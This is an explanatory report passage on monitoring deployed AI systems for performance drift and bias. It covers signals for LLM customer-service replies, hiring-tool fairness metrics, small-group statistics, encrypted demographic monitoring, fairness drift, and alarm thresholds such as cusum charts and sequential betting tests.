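Researchers rarely know when real drift began. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) argues that this has led them to rely too much on synthetic data, and that it's unclear whether the results hold in the real world. As a compromise, it inserts four kinds of simulated drift into seven real data streams. Evidence from live use is even scarcer. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* finds only a few recent reports on operational monitoring in medicine. The studies of veterans and of the four hospital systems were retrospective, so they show which signals changed, but not whether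 anyone would have acted on them in time.

### Signals for open-ended text

A language model's draft replies to a shop's customers can't be scored later the way yes-or-no answers can. Two good replies may share almost no words, and a fluent reply may be wrong, so the shop has to measure something narrower than overall quality.

Software can check some properties of a text. In ETSI's example of a support assistant, software scans outputs and logs for personal data every week and whenever a new version goes into service. A shop could similarly check whether every order number in a reply exists, or whether a promised refund matches the price paid. Such checks take little enough computation to run on every reply, but a reply can pass them all and still give bad advice.

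Another signal is whether staff rewrite a draft before sending it or a customer writes back about the same problem. These reactions work like late and selective labels, since staff correct only the mistakes they notice and some customers give up without writing back. If staff became too busy to read the drafts, they would make fewer corrections, and the assistant would appear to have improved.

The shop could also ask the model how sure it is. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested this with eight models that judged their own progress on physical tasks like those a robot might do. All eight overestimated their accuracy, but their confidence was generally higher when they were right than when they were wrong. The paper recommends using corrected confidence to choose which cases to check again. Customer service may differ from robotics, but if the pattern holds there, the model's average confidence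 would be a poor measure of its accuracy, while its confidence in each reply would still help the shop choose which replies to review.

Drift in the questions is easy to measure once software has sorted them by topic. If questions about returns rise from 20% to 40% of the total, the population stability index will show the change. But if the shop cuts its returns period from 30 days to 14 and nobody updates the assistant, the index will miss the problem, because customers still ask the same questions. The assistant will also give the same confident replies, although any that mention 30 days are now wrong.

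Someone who knows the new returns policy has to read the replies to catch that error. Marking a random sample against written criteria is the closest the shop can get to measuring an error rate for open-ended text, but it is slow and imprecise. If a reviewer finds 10 bad replies in 200, the measured rate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2.4% to 9%. Another AI model could mark far more replies, though the shop would have to find out how often that model marks them wrongly. The returns error would probably turn up in the first sample a human reviewer read, because it affects a common question, but a mistake that affects one reply in a thousand would probably not appear among 200.

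## Bias signals and what they miss

A firm can measure accuracy on all applicants together, but it has to measure fairness group by group. This leaves fewer people in each comparison and requires personal data that many firms don't hold. The firm also has to choose which difference between the groups to measure, and this choice can determine what gets audited.

### Choosing a metric

The impact ratio is common in hiring because of the four-fifths rule, which comes from guidelines that US federal agencies adopted in 1978. The guidelines treat a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of adverse impact, but a ratio that low doesn't prove discrimination.

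The four-fifths rule may soon lose its official standing. In June 2026, the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the guidelines containing the rule rest on an unconstitutional reading of federal employment law. Former leaders of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces that law, dispute this and cite decades of Supreme Court decisions, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*. The National Law Review reported that summer that the EEOC planned to withdraw its interpretive parts of the guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026. A firm can still use 0.80 as a trigger, but it may have to justify that threshold without relying on the guidelines.

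A simpler signal is the gap in selection rates, one group's rate minus the other's. A model satisfies demographic parity when this gap is zero. Either the gap or the ratio can be the stricter test, although Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, treat a small gap as a stronger requirement than the four-fifths rule. Suppose one trigger starts an audit when the ratio falls below 0.80, and another when the gap exceeds five percentage points. If a tool selects 2% of men and 1% of women, the ratio is 0.50 and the gap is one point, so only the ratio trigger starts an audit. If it selects 50% of men and 41% of women, the ratio is 0.82 and the gap is nine points, so only the gap trigger does.

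In Barcelona, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from 6.5 points to 1.3, but Galdón-Clavell notes that the overall shortlisting rate also fell, from about 18% to 9%. Halving both groups' rates would have halved the gap to about 3.3 points without making the process any fairer. The rest of the fall occurred because the two rates really did converge, though the cause is unknown.

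Other signals compare error rates. Equal opportunity requires a tool to recommend the same share of suitable people in each group. Equalised odds also requires it to recommend the same share of unsuitable people in each group. The table uses invented data for a month in which the retailer's hiring tool scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women for each of two jobs.

| | Till: men | Till: women | Warehouse: men | Warehouse: women |
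|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 500 | 300 | 500 | 500 |
| Suitable and recommended | 450 (90%) | 270 (90%) | 450 (90%) | 300 (60%) |
| Unsuitable and recommended | 50 (10%) | 70 (10%) | 50 (10%) | 200 (40%) |
| All recommended | 500 | 340 | 500 | 500 |
| Women's impact ratio | | 0.68 | | 1.00 |

A trigger based on the impact ratio would start an audit of the till jobs, where the tool has the same error rates for men and women. It would miss the warehouse jobs, where the tool is four times as likely to turn away a suitable woman as a suitable man. A trigger based on error rates would start an audit of the warehouse jobs but not the till jobs.

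The retailer can't avoid the choice by asking for equality on both measures. A group's selection rate is the average of the rates at which the tool recommends suitable and unsuitable people, weighted by each type's share of the group. If the proportion of suitable people differs between groups, equal error rates produce equal selection rates only when the tool recommends suitable and unsuitable people equally often, which would make it useless. A review of medical data mining, *The ethics of data mining in healthcare*, calls the selection of a metric a policy choice.

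Error rates seem the better guide for the warehouse, but they require labels, which the retailer lacks for the women it rejects. The labels it has may also be biased. If managers underrate women at the tills, fewer women will be labelled suitable, and the equal error rates in the table won't show this. The impact ratio needs no labels, so it is easier to use as a trigger, but it doesn't show whether the tool picks the right people.

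### Small groups and chance

Suppose a fair tool selects 10% of men and 10% of women, and the retailer's alarm goes off only when the women's measured rate is less than 0.8 times the men's. On average, the women's rate is two percentage points above that limit. With 100 applicants in each group, the standard error of this margin is about 3.8 points, so by the normal approximation the alarm goes off about 30% of the time. With 1,000 in each group, the standard error is 1.2 points, and the false-alarm rate is about 5%.

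New York City's audits divide by whichever rate is higher, which roughly doubles these figures because a low ratio for either sex now counts as a failure. A fair tool with 100 applicants per group would then fail about 60% of the time.

Small samples also hide real bias. If the tool's true selection rates were 10% for men and 7% for women, a ratio of 0.70, the retailer's alarm would go off about 61% of the time with 100 applicants per group and 82% with 1,000. With 100 per group, an alarm is only about twice as likely for the biased tool as for the fair one, so an alarm is weak evidence of bias.

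The problem is worse for combinations such as sex and ethnicity. Suppose 1,000 people apply in a month, 20 of them are women from one ethnic minority, and the reference group's selection rate is 10%. A fair tool would select two of the 20 women on average, but it would have a 12% chance of selecting none and a 39% chance of selecting at most one. Selecting one gives a ratio of 0.50. Waiting until 1,000 women from this minority had applied would take the retailer more than four years.

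Even national datasets can include too few patients from some groups to show bias. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) studied 1.74 million operations on US veterans but compared only Black and white patients by race, because the other groups were too small. Asian and Pacific Islander patients had about 500 operations a quarter. At the overall death rate of 1%, that is about five deaths a quarter, far too few to show whether predictions of death were getting worse for them.

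A large disparity can still show in a small group. In Barcelona, staff shortlisted 3.5% of the 285 non-binary candidates and 11.9% of men, a difference that chance alone would very rarely produce. For smaller disparities, the retailer can require a minimum number of applicants or statistical significance before an alarm goes off. Either rule reduces false alarms but makes bias against small groups harder to detect. Sequential tests can control the false alarms that come from checking the same data every week, but they can't make up for a shortage of applicants.

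### When nobody knows who belongs to which group

Employers often don't have the data they need to calculate a bias signal. In Barcelona, 24% of the records lacked the candidate's gender. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have stated their race or ethnicity in a voluntary survey. US employers may also lose one reason to collect such data, because the EEOC (2026) proposed in July to abolish the reports in which employers count their workers by sex, race and ethnicity.

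Asking people is the most direct remedy, but those who answer may differ from those who don't. LinkedIn tried to correct for this statistically. The corrected figures showed the direction of the bias correctly, but its size was hard to determine, and each AI system would have needed its own correction.

LinkedIn now relies mainly on inferring race from surnames and locations, using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. For each race, the software multiplies the share of people with the surname who belong to that race by the share of that race's population who live in the area. It then scales the results so they add up to one. Say 40% of people with a surname are Black and 60% are white, and the area is home to 0.03% of the country's Black population and 0.01% of its white population. The products are in the ratio 0.4 × 0.03 to 0.6 × 0.01, or two to one. A person with that surname in that area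 therefore counts as two-thirds Black and one-third white in the group averages, rather than being assigned to a single race.

The method assumes that surname and location are unrelated within each race, which Osoba and colleagues say is probably false. The method also tends to understate some disparities. Suppose half of the applicants are each 80% likely to be Black and 20% likely to be white, and the figures are reversed for the other half. The tool selects 12% of Black applicants and 20% of white applicants, a true ratio of 0.60, so it selects 13.6% of the first half and 18.4% of the second. Weighting each person by their race probabilities gives estimated selection rates of 14.6% for Black applicants and 17.4% for white applicants, a ratio of 0.83, so an alarm set at 0.80 wouldn't go off. The understatement disappears if the tool discriminates only through surnames and neighbourhoods,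 but an auditor usually won't know whether it does.

LinkedIn's system encrypts the data so that the team with the race estimates can't see the model's results, and vice versa. It found low bias in the two ranking systems described in the paper, but it counts a disparity only if the groups' confidence intervals don't all overlap. This test is stricter than usual, so it will miss some real differences. The team also combined Black, Hispanic and Native American members to get enough data for one measurement, which could hide a problem affecting only one of these groups. It had to leave out residents of some US states because of local privacy laws.

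This approach would be hard to copy in the European Union because it depends on official US racial categories and census surname tables. Osoba and colleagues point out that EU countries have no shared definition of ethnicity. Depending on the country, the relevant distinction may be migration status, religion, or Roma or African descent.

### Encrypted monitoring at InfoJobs

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, firms generally can't process data on ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation without an exception such as explicit consent. Consent must be freely given, and a job applicant may be afraid to refuse an employer. The AI Act allows providers to use such data to detect bias during development. According to *Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026), this permission doesn't cover the monitoring that the Act requires after release. An amendment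 under negotiation when the paper was written would have extended the permission to deployers, but not to monitoring.

He and colleagues worked with InfoJobs, a Spanish job site, on a way around this. After applicants learn the result of their application, the site sends them to a page run by an independent third party, where they can choose to state their ethnicity or other details. The third party turns the answer into a numerical code, uses a random number to split the code into two pieces, and deletes the original. If the code for an applicant's group is 2 and the random number is 7,351, the employer receives 7,353 and the third party keeps −7,351. The two pieces add up to 2, but neither party can recover the code alone.

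The employer and the third party then run a joint computation that adds the pieces in encrypted form and reveals only group totals, such as the selection rate for each ethnicity. Applicants who decline to answer get a dummy code that the computation ignores, so the employer can't tell who took part. The protection fails if the employer and the third party secretly combine their pieces.

InfoJobs ran the calculation on 1.78 million applications for 8,429 job offers from the first half of 2024, and it took about 46 minutes. In a separate test on artificial data, the encrypted calculation gave almost exactly the same results as an unencrypted one. Computing power is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle to checks like these.

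However, InfoJobs simulated the third party on its own systems in the trial and used only age and gender, which candidates had already volunteered to the site. Nobody asked applicants for their ethnicity, so it is unknown how many would have given it. With an average of 211 applications per offer, a response rate as low as LinkedIn's would mean about 13 people per offer gave their ethnicity, too few to measure most disparities.

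*When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (He, Jahangirirad and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 833 job seekers in Europe about sharing their data. Respondents trusted research centres more than commercial companies to handle it. When asked directly, they gave most weight to privacy protection and the type of information collected, but in simulated choices the purpose of the monitoring and a payment mattered more. The choices were hypothetical, and people who had just been rejected for a job might choose differently. The paper also cites research on another safeguard, adding random noise to the published totals. At a moderate level of privacy, this gave reliable fairness measurements with 1,000 people, but much stronger privacy required more than 5,000.

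InfoJobs also couldn't use the system for automatic alarms straight away, because it was hard to set thresholds that suited both the law and the job. EU law has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule. Courts look at whether a practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and whether the employer can justify it, and a ratio can't settle either question. To compare error rates, the developers needed to know which candidates were qualified. Labelling so many by hand was impractical, so they used the site's own matching scores as a stand-in. Any bias in those scores would carry over into the fairness measure.

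### Harms that a group average hides

Even with complete data on a large group, an unfair process can look fair on average. In Barcelona, women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But their impact ratio for shortlisting was 0.79 in mid-salary jobs, 0.76 in full-time jobs and 0.77 among candidates aged 46 to 55. In low-paid and part-time jobs it was slightly above 1.

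Galdón-Clavell presents this as an overall figure hiding disparities within it. This is partly true, but the overall figure measures hiring, while the others measure shortlisting. A signal that tracked overall shortlisting would also have shown a gap, so the stage at which the firm measures matters. The data also lacked candidates' experience and qualifications, which could explain some of the differences.

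As with the over-55s in Barcelona, a selection rate misses people who never enter the process. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply each month, and the retailer hires 20 of each. Word then spreads that women fare badly in interviews, and only 40 women apply. If the retailer hires eight of them, the impact ratio is still 1.00, although it now hires 12 fewer women a month. If the women who still apply are the strongest candidates, the ratio may rise. The retailer could detect this by tracking the number of applicants from each group.

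Such effects can compound. If the retailer retrains its tool on the people it hired, the model will have fewer women to learn from each year. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulator for feedback loops of this kind, in which a system's decisions change its environment and that in turn changes later decisions. The paper warns that unfairness can develop over time even when the immediate outcomes are fair, so a trigger that checks only this month's decisions may go off late or not at all.

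Bias can also move to a decision that nobody measures. *Auditing a Moving Target* cites a study of ride-sharing apps that had changed what drivers could see about a passenger before accepting a trip. After the change, Mejia and Parker no longer found the discrimination that others had documented at the acceptance stage. They found it in cancellations after drivers had accepted, so acceptance rates alone would have wrongly suggested that the discrimination had ended.

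Pay is an obvious place to look for bias in hiring. In Barcelona, the vacancies matched to women had an average minimum salary €1,147 lower than those matched to men, and a gap remained within 15 of 20 sectors. A signal based only on who gets a job would miss this, but looking only at amounts can also miss bias. In Facchini's study, the successor model's bias showed mainly in whether it funded founders at all.

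Some harms are visible only when decisions are compared across employers. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied decisions that one vendor's hiring algorithms made for several employers. Their findings support the view that such algorithms can have an adverse impact, and raise the possibility that employers who share an algorithm will reach similar decisions about the same people. If ten retailers use the same tool and it misjudges an applicant, all ten could reject that person. Each retailer's impact ratio could still be acceptable, because the ratio doesn't track individuals across employers.

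### Fairness drift

Researchers use the term fairness drift for disparities that emerge or change after a system goes into use. It can happen even if nobody alters the model. Suppose that in January, half of the men and half of the women who applied for till jobs were suitable. With the error rates in the earlier table, the tool would have recommended 50% of each, a ratio of 1.00. An advertisement then attracts many women without experience, and only 30% of the women who apply are suitable. The ratio falls to 0.68, although the tool's error rates have not changed.

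*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves that this pattern is general. If the share of positive cases changes within groups but those cases still look the same to the model, some fairness measures stay fixed and others drift. Adjusting the model would be a poor remedy in the retailer's case because the cause is a badly aimed advertisement.

To study fairness drift, Davis and colleagues trained models on operations performed in 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, then tested them every quarter from 2014 to 2023. One set of models stayed fixed. In the other, a decline in calibration for patients as a whole triggered an update. The death model was updated twice, the readmission model six times and the pneumonia model four times.

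The pneumonia model became less accurate for both Black and white patients, with a larger drop for Black patients. The updates improved accuracy for both groups but did not close the gap. The model's calibration gap between men and women narrowed because its predictions got worse for men and stayed stable for women. The accuracy gap between men and women widened over the same period, so a monitor tracking calibration would have shown an improvement, while one tracking accuracy would have shown a growing problem.

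Updating the pneumonia model improved calibration more for men than for women, which left a larger gap between the sexes in later years than if the model had not been updated. The data contained ten times as many operations on men as on women, so overall calibration mostly reflected calibration for men. In the readmission model, updates brought the accuracy gap between the sexes back close to its original size. The study was exploratory, and its models imitated a widely used surgical risk calculator but were not used in care. Still, its results are a good reason not to rely on an overall performance trigger to protect smaller groups.

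*Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) studied a system in use, the property assessments that determine homeowners' tax bills in Cook County, Illinois. The county reassesses each of its three areas every three years and keeps the values fixed in between. It had long assessed cheaper homes at a higher share of their market price than expensive ones, so owners of cheaper homes paid too much tax relative to owners of expensive homes.

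This kind of unfairness can shrink even when assessments don't change. Suppose a $100,000 home is assessed at $100,000 and a $400,000 home at $240,000, so their assessment ratios are 100% and 60%. If the cheaper home then doubles in price and the other rises by a quarter, the ratios become 50% and 48%. A much smaller shift of this kind happened in the southern suburbs. In 2017, a home that sold for twice as much as another typically had an assessment ratio about 27% lower. Rising prices in cheaper neighbourhoods reduced the difference to about 23% before the county reassessed any homes.

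The county later introduced a machine-learning model, which removed about half of the over-assessment of cheaper homes in Chicago in 2021 but had no detectable effect on it in the southern suburbs in 2023. Part of the distortion in the suburbs had already disappeared, and prices stopped rising in the neighbourhoods where they had risen fastest, which left the new assessments too high. An auditor who examined only one of these areas could easily have credited or blamed the model for the effects of changes in the housing market.

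Liu concludes that fairness audits should follow movements in the market instead of the calendar. The southern suburbs partly support this, because a change trigger would not have gone off while the assessments were fixed. But the drift, which in this case made the system fairer, was gradual enough for a yearly audit to detect. Assessors also have an unusually good signal, because every sale gives them a price to compare with their own valuation.

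## Setting thresholds: false alarms and late alarms

A signal can't start an audit until someone sets a threshold for it. The third premise of the case for triggers is that thresholds can make alarms both prompt and few. Two averages measure this. The average time to a false alarm, which is how long a firm waits for an alarm when nothing has changed, should be long. The average detection delay, which is the time from a change to the alarm, should be short. Making a threshold easier to cross shortens both.

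### Limits on a single reading

Suppose the hiring tool scores 600 applications a day and normally recommends 40% of them. Chance alone makes the daily figure vary, with a standard deviation of two percentage points. The provider plots the figure on a control chart, a method from factory quality control, and sets alarm limits three standard deviations on either side of the average, at 34% and 46%.

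If the readings follow a normal distribution, 0.27% of them fall outside these limits by chance, so a false alarm occurs about every 370 days, according to *What are Variables Control Charts?* in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute. If the tool starts to recommend 46% of applicants, a shift of three standard deviations, the alarm goes off after two days on average. At 42%, a shift of one standard deviation, it takes an average of 44 days.

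Firms usually track more than one metric. Three measures for each of ten groups make 30 metrics, and if these vary independently, at least one crosses its three-standard-deviation limit by chance about every 13 days. The table, calculated from the normal distribution, shows the effect of moving the limits.

| Limit, in standard deviations | Days to a false alarm, one metric | Days to a false alarm, 30 metrics | Days to detect a lasting shift of one standard deviation |
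|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22 | 1.3 | 6 |
| 3 | 370 | 13 | 44 |
| 3.5 | 2,150 | 72 | 161 |
| 3.92 | 11,300 | 380 | 570 |

With 30 metrics, the provider would need limits of 3.92 standard deviations to get back to about one false alarm a year. The provider would then take about 570 days on average to notice a small shift in one metric, so a yearly audit would probably find it sooner.

Real metrics depart from these assumptions. Many overlap, so their false alarms tend to come on the same days, which makes the 13-day figure somewhat pessimistic. But NIST advises against three-standard-deviation limits for highly skewed data, which could include daily counts of complaints. Some users add pattern rules, such as an alarm after eight consecutive readings on the same side of the average. The standard set of these rules catches small shifts sooner but raises the false alarm rate to about one in 92 readings.

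### Adding up small deviations

A limit on single readings ignores everything before the latest one. A cumulative sum chart, or cusum, instead keeps a running total of how far the readings have been above average. After each reading, software updates the total:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + deviation − k)

The deviation is the reading's distance above the normal average, in standard deviations. An alarm goes off when the total exceeds a limit, h. A second total tracks readings below the average in the same way. A common rule of thumb is to set k at half the shift the firm wants to detect and h at 4 or 5.

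The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives an example using simulated readings with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. After the seventh reading, the true average rises to about 56.5. With k at 0.5 and h at 5, the total is 0.14 just before the shift and then grows as follows.

| Reading | Value | Deviation | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 59.8 | 1.95 | 0.14 + 1.95 − 0.5 | 1.59 |
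| 9 | 59.5 | 1.89 | 1.59 + 1.89 − 0.5 | 2.98 |
| 10 | 59.3 | 1.86 | 2.98 + 1.86 − 0.5 | 4.34 |
| 11 | 55.7 | 1.14 | 4.34 + 1.14 − 0.5 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 57.2 | 1.43 | 4.98 + 1.43 − 0.5 | 5.91 |

The alarm goes off at the twelfth reading, the fifth since the shift. All 15 readings in the example are within 2.2 standard deviations of 50, so a three-standard-deviation limit would have raised no alarm.

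The subtraction of k keeps the false alarms down. While nothing is wrong, the deviations average zero, so each step tends to lower the total by 0.5 and the total keeps returning to zero. After a lasting shift of one standard deviation, each step adds 0.5 on average, and the total reaches 5 after about ten readings. The chapter compares the two kinds of chart by the average number of readings before an alarm:

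| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Three-standard-deviation limit | Cusum (k = 0.5, h = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The cusum chart gives fewer false alarms than the Shewhart chart and finds small shifts about four times as fast, which is good evidence for the third premise. It is slightly slower to detect large, sudden changes, so many users run both charts together and accept the false alarms from each.

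A cusum can also help check a repair. If the firm restarts the total at half of h instead of zero, a remaining shift of one standard deviation sets off the alarm after 6.4 readings on average instead of 10.4. The average time to a false alarm falls only from 465 to 430 readings. This would suit ETSI's scheme, where the next round of measurement has to show whether a repair worked.

However, both charts detect changes from a baseline, which the firm sets from past data. If the hiring tool has favoured men since its first day, its impact ratio will be steady and neither chart will raise an alarm. Someone has to examine the tool before its past readings can serve as a baseline.

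### Why repeated significance tests fail

A firm could instead test for unfairness directly, with a significance test at the 5% level. If the tool is fair, running the test once on a sample size fixed beforehand carries a 5% chance of a false alarm. But if an analyst runs it every week on that week's applicants, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%. If each weekly test uses all the data collected so far, the risk grows more slowly, because successive tests share most of their data, but it keeps growing as long as testing continues.

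Using simulated data, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) found in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* that a standard method with a 10% error rate kept to that rate when they checked it once, but soon exceeded it when they checked after every new observation. In some experiments by Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, repeated testing without a correction gave false alarms more than half the time.

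Analysts can correct for this by dividing the 5% among the tests, for example by allowing 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second and so on, which keeps the total chance of a false alarm within 5%. By the tenth test, though, the allowance is only about 0.005%, so an alarm requires very strong evidence and will tend to come late.

### Betting against fairness

Chugg and colleagues propose a test that an auditor can check after every applicant. An imaginary bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the tool treats two groups differently. For each pair of applicants, one man and one woman, the bettor's wealth changes like this:

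new wealth = old wealth × (1 + stake × (man's result − woman's result))

A result is 1 if the tool recommends the person and 0 if it doesn't. The bettor chooses the stake before seeing the pair, and makes it negative to bet that the tool favours women. With a stake of 0.4, wealth grows by 40% when the tool recommends only the man, shrinks by 40% when it recommends only the woman, and otherwise stays the same. If the tool recommends only the man in the first two pairs and only the woman in the third, wealth goes from 1 to 1.4, then 1.96, then 1.18.

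If the tool selects men and women at the same rate, no choice of stakes gives the bettor an expected profit. Ville's inequality, a result in probability theory, then implies that the bettor's wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. An auditor who wants a false-alarm risk of at most 5% therefore stops the test and declares the tool unfair when wealth reaches 20. For a 1% risk, the threshold is 100.

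Suppose the tool recommends 50% of men and 30% of women, and the bettor uses a fixed stake of 0.4. In 100 random pairs, the tool will recommend only the man in about 35 and only the woman in about 15. Those results would multiply the bettor's wealth by about 61, and it would typically pass 20 after about 73 pairs. If the tool instead recommended 40% of each, the bettor would have about 24 wins and 24 losses, and would typically be left with less than 0.02. In the real method, software starts with a stake of zero and adjusts it after each pair, so nobody needs to know the size or direction of the gap in advance.

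The 5% limit applies to the whole test, however often the auditor checks it. The test will eventually detect a lasting gap, but a small one may take a long time to detect, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of pairs required. The test may also miss a gap that opens and then closes. The absence of an alarm therefore doesn't show that the tool is fair, especially for small groups.

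Chugg and colleagues tried the betting test on data about credit defaults, the US census and health insurance. At a given rate of false alarms, it almost always detected unfairness sooner than ordinary tests. They also replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps. The betting test stayed within its false-alarm limit, while even the corrected version of the ordinary test sometimes had a false-alarm rate above 10%, the highest limit they had set.

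Few auditors would want an alarm for a gap of a tenth of a percentage point, so the test also has a version with a tolerance. This version is slow when the true gap is just over the tolerance. By the paper's formula, if the tolerance is five percentage points, detecting a gap of seven points takes at least 25 times as many pairs as detecting a gap of 15. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026), which uses a different sequential test, also reports ambiguous results near regulatory thresholds. A regulator that sets a limit of five points should therefore expect slow answers about tools whose gaps are closest to that limit.

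### Ignoring harmless changes

A similar method can track a model's error rate. Podkopaev and Ramdas want an alarm only when the rate has risen by more than a set tolerance, so that harmless drift doesn't trigger one. Their software calculates a cautiously high estimate of the error rate before deployment and a cautiously low estimate of the rate since, and raises an alarm when the low estimate exceeds the high one by more than the tolerance.

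This caution limits false alarms but effectively widens the tolerance. In one of their simulations, which used 1,000 labelled cases from before deployment, the high estimate was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured rate. With the same gap, a measured error rate of 10% and a tolerance of five points, the alarm would go off only if the low estimate exceeded 17.5%. A rise to 17% would probably never set it off, although that is two points beyond the tolerance.

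They also tested the method on a model that reads handwritten digits. Of the distortions they applied to the images, only moving the digit within the frame consistently harmed accuracy, although it looks like the mildest one to a person. A detector that raised an alarm for every visible change would have led to investigations of the harmless distortions too.

When conditions keep changing, Podkopaev and Ramdas's method tracks the average error rate since deployment, which can hide a recent failure. Suppose a model has a 10% error rate for 300 days, and then the rate jumps to 30%. The average takes another 180 days to reach 17.5%. As a remedy, they describe starting a new test at every step and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. A single test at the 1% level limits the chance of ever having a false alarm to 1%, while the repeated tests only guarantee an average of at least 100 steps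 before one.

Later work has reduced the delay. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor that bets on how unusual each of a model's errors is compared with earlier ones. If the inputs change, the monitor corrects for this by importance weighting and raises an alarm only if the correction doesn't account for the errors. For a tool that predicts sepsis, a shift towards younger patients might not need an alarm, but a new infection that is unusually severe in children would. A second monitor tracks only the inputs. If the main alarm goes off and the second monitor shows no change, the relation between inputs and correct answers has probably changed.

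On three datasets, with the chance of ever raising a false alarm limited to 1%, WATCH detected harmful changes after an average of 116 to 190 observations, compared with 537 to 803 for the method by Podkopaev and Ramdas. The advantage mostly disappeared with the weaker kind of guarantee, set at an average of 20,000 observations between false alarms. WATCH then took 102 to 156 observations, and the faster version of the older method took 111 to 193. Much of the delay in the first comparison therefore came from the very strict guarantee, which a firm that can tolerate an occasional false alarm may not need. Prinster and colleagues later added an assumption missing from their original theory, but this doesn't affect these results.

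All these error-rate monitors need labels. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a small number of labels with a second model's guesses. Suppose an AI model grades 2,000 customer-service replies and calls 8% of them bad. On another 100 replies, the model calls 6% bad and a human reviewer calls 9% bad. The model's figure was three points too low on those 100, so the corrected estimate for all the replies is 11%. In the paper's experiments, this method raised alarms sooner than using the human labels alone, with the same kind of false-alarm guarantee and no assumption about how good the second model is. The firm still needs some human labels in every round.

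The third premise therefore holds for large or lasting changes in systems with plenty of data, but not for small changes in small groups or for errors whose labels take a year to arrive. In those cases, changing the threshold can't make up for the missing evidence. Each metric a firm adds also means either more false alarms or later alarms on the other metrics.

### Alarm fatigue

A threshold also has to suit the people who respond to the alarms. The evidence comes mostly from hospitals, where staff have used automatic alarms for decades. According to *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems*, research has found that between 86% and 99.5% of alarms from patient monitors are false. Intensive care nurses must respond to an average of 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day, and some ignore alarms or inappropriately turn them off.

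*Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* describes a seven-day count of 2,176 alarms in a children's intensive care unit. Of these, 68% were false and 26% came from staff handling the patient or equipment. Only 119 (5.5%) led to a change in treatment. *Nurses' Perceptions and Practices Toward Clinical Alarms* cites a US survey of more than 1,300 hospital staff in 2005 and 2006, in which 81% said nuisance alarms were frequent and 78% said they reduced trust and caused clinicians to disable them inappropriately.

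A machine-learning team with 30 metrics would get a false alarm every 13 days, while a nurse gets many in an hour. But the proportion of alarms that are false could be just as high. If the system has one real problem a year and the monitoring catches it, about 28 of the team's 29 alarms that year, or 97%, would be false. An engineer who has investigated 20 alarms and found nothing may not look very hard at the next. A firm with 50 such systems would have about four false alarms a day. It is uncertain how soon a team would start to ignore alarms, because the hospital figures come from a workplace with far more of them.

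An inexpensive second check can spare the auditors most false alarms. An engineer could respond to each alarm by taking a fresh reading the next day, and call an auditor only if it is at least two standard deviations from normal in the same direction. Chance produces such a reading about 2.3% of the time, so a false alarm would reach the auditor about every 18 months instead of every 13 days. The second check would confirm a real shift of three standard deviations 84% of the time, but a shift of one standard deviation only 16% of the time. A firm that cares about small shifts would therefore do better to take several fresh readings or use a cusum. The Bell Labs and Siemens auditing systems dealt with false alarms by sending different levels of alarm to different people.

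### Who sets the threshold, and who may loosen it

Under ETSI's scheme, the provider chooses the thresholds and has to justify them by the system's intended use. The provider therefore makes two separate decisions. The first is how much worse the system may get before someone must act, such as a fall of five points in a group's selection rate. The people affected bear the consequences, so there is a good case for leaving this decision to a regulator, or to an auditor the provider can't overrule. The second is how many false alarms are worth investigating, which mainly affects the provider's own time and money.

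A regulator could combine the two by capping the average delay for a given amount of harm. For example, it might require that a lasting five-point fall set off an alarm within 30 days on average. The provider could then use any test, such as a cusum or a betting test, if it showed by simulation that the test met the requirement. To get fewer false alarms, the provider would have to collect more data or use a better test, because a looser threshold would break the 30-day rule.

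Without such a rule, loosening the threshold is the easiest response to repeated alarms. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* lists resetting alarm limits to unsafe ranges, along with silencing alarms, among the consequences of alarm fatigue in hospitals. In the hiring example, moving the limits from 3 to 3.5 standard deviations would reduce false alarms across the 30 metrics from one every 13 days to one every 72. But the average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation would rise from 44 days to 161. The firm would notice the fewer alarms immediately, but it might not learn about the longer delay until something went wrong.

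Sometimes the firm is right that the alarms are false. If weekend applicants differ from weekday applicants, the chart may raise an alarm every Saturday. A separate baseline for weekends would remove these alarms without making the chart less sensitive on other days. Before loosening a limit, the firm should at least investigate the alarms that prompted the change and rerun past data to see which known problems the new limit would have missed. It should also record the old limit, the new one and the reason for the change. An outside auditor could approve the change in advance, or the scheme could treat any loosening as a change trigger, so that a firm couldn't avoid an audit by moving the limit.

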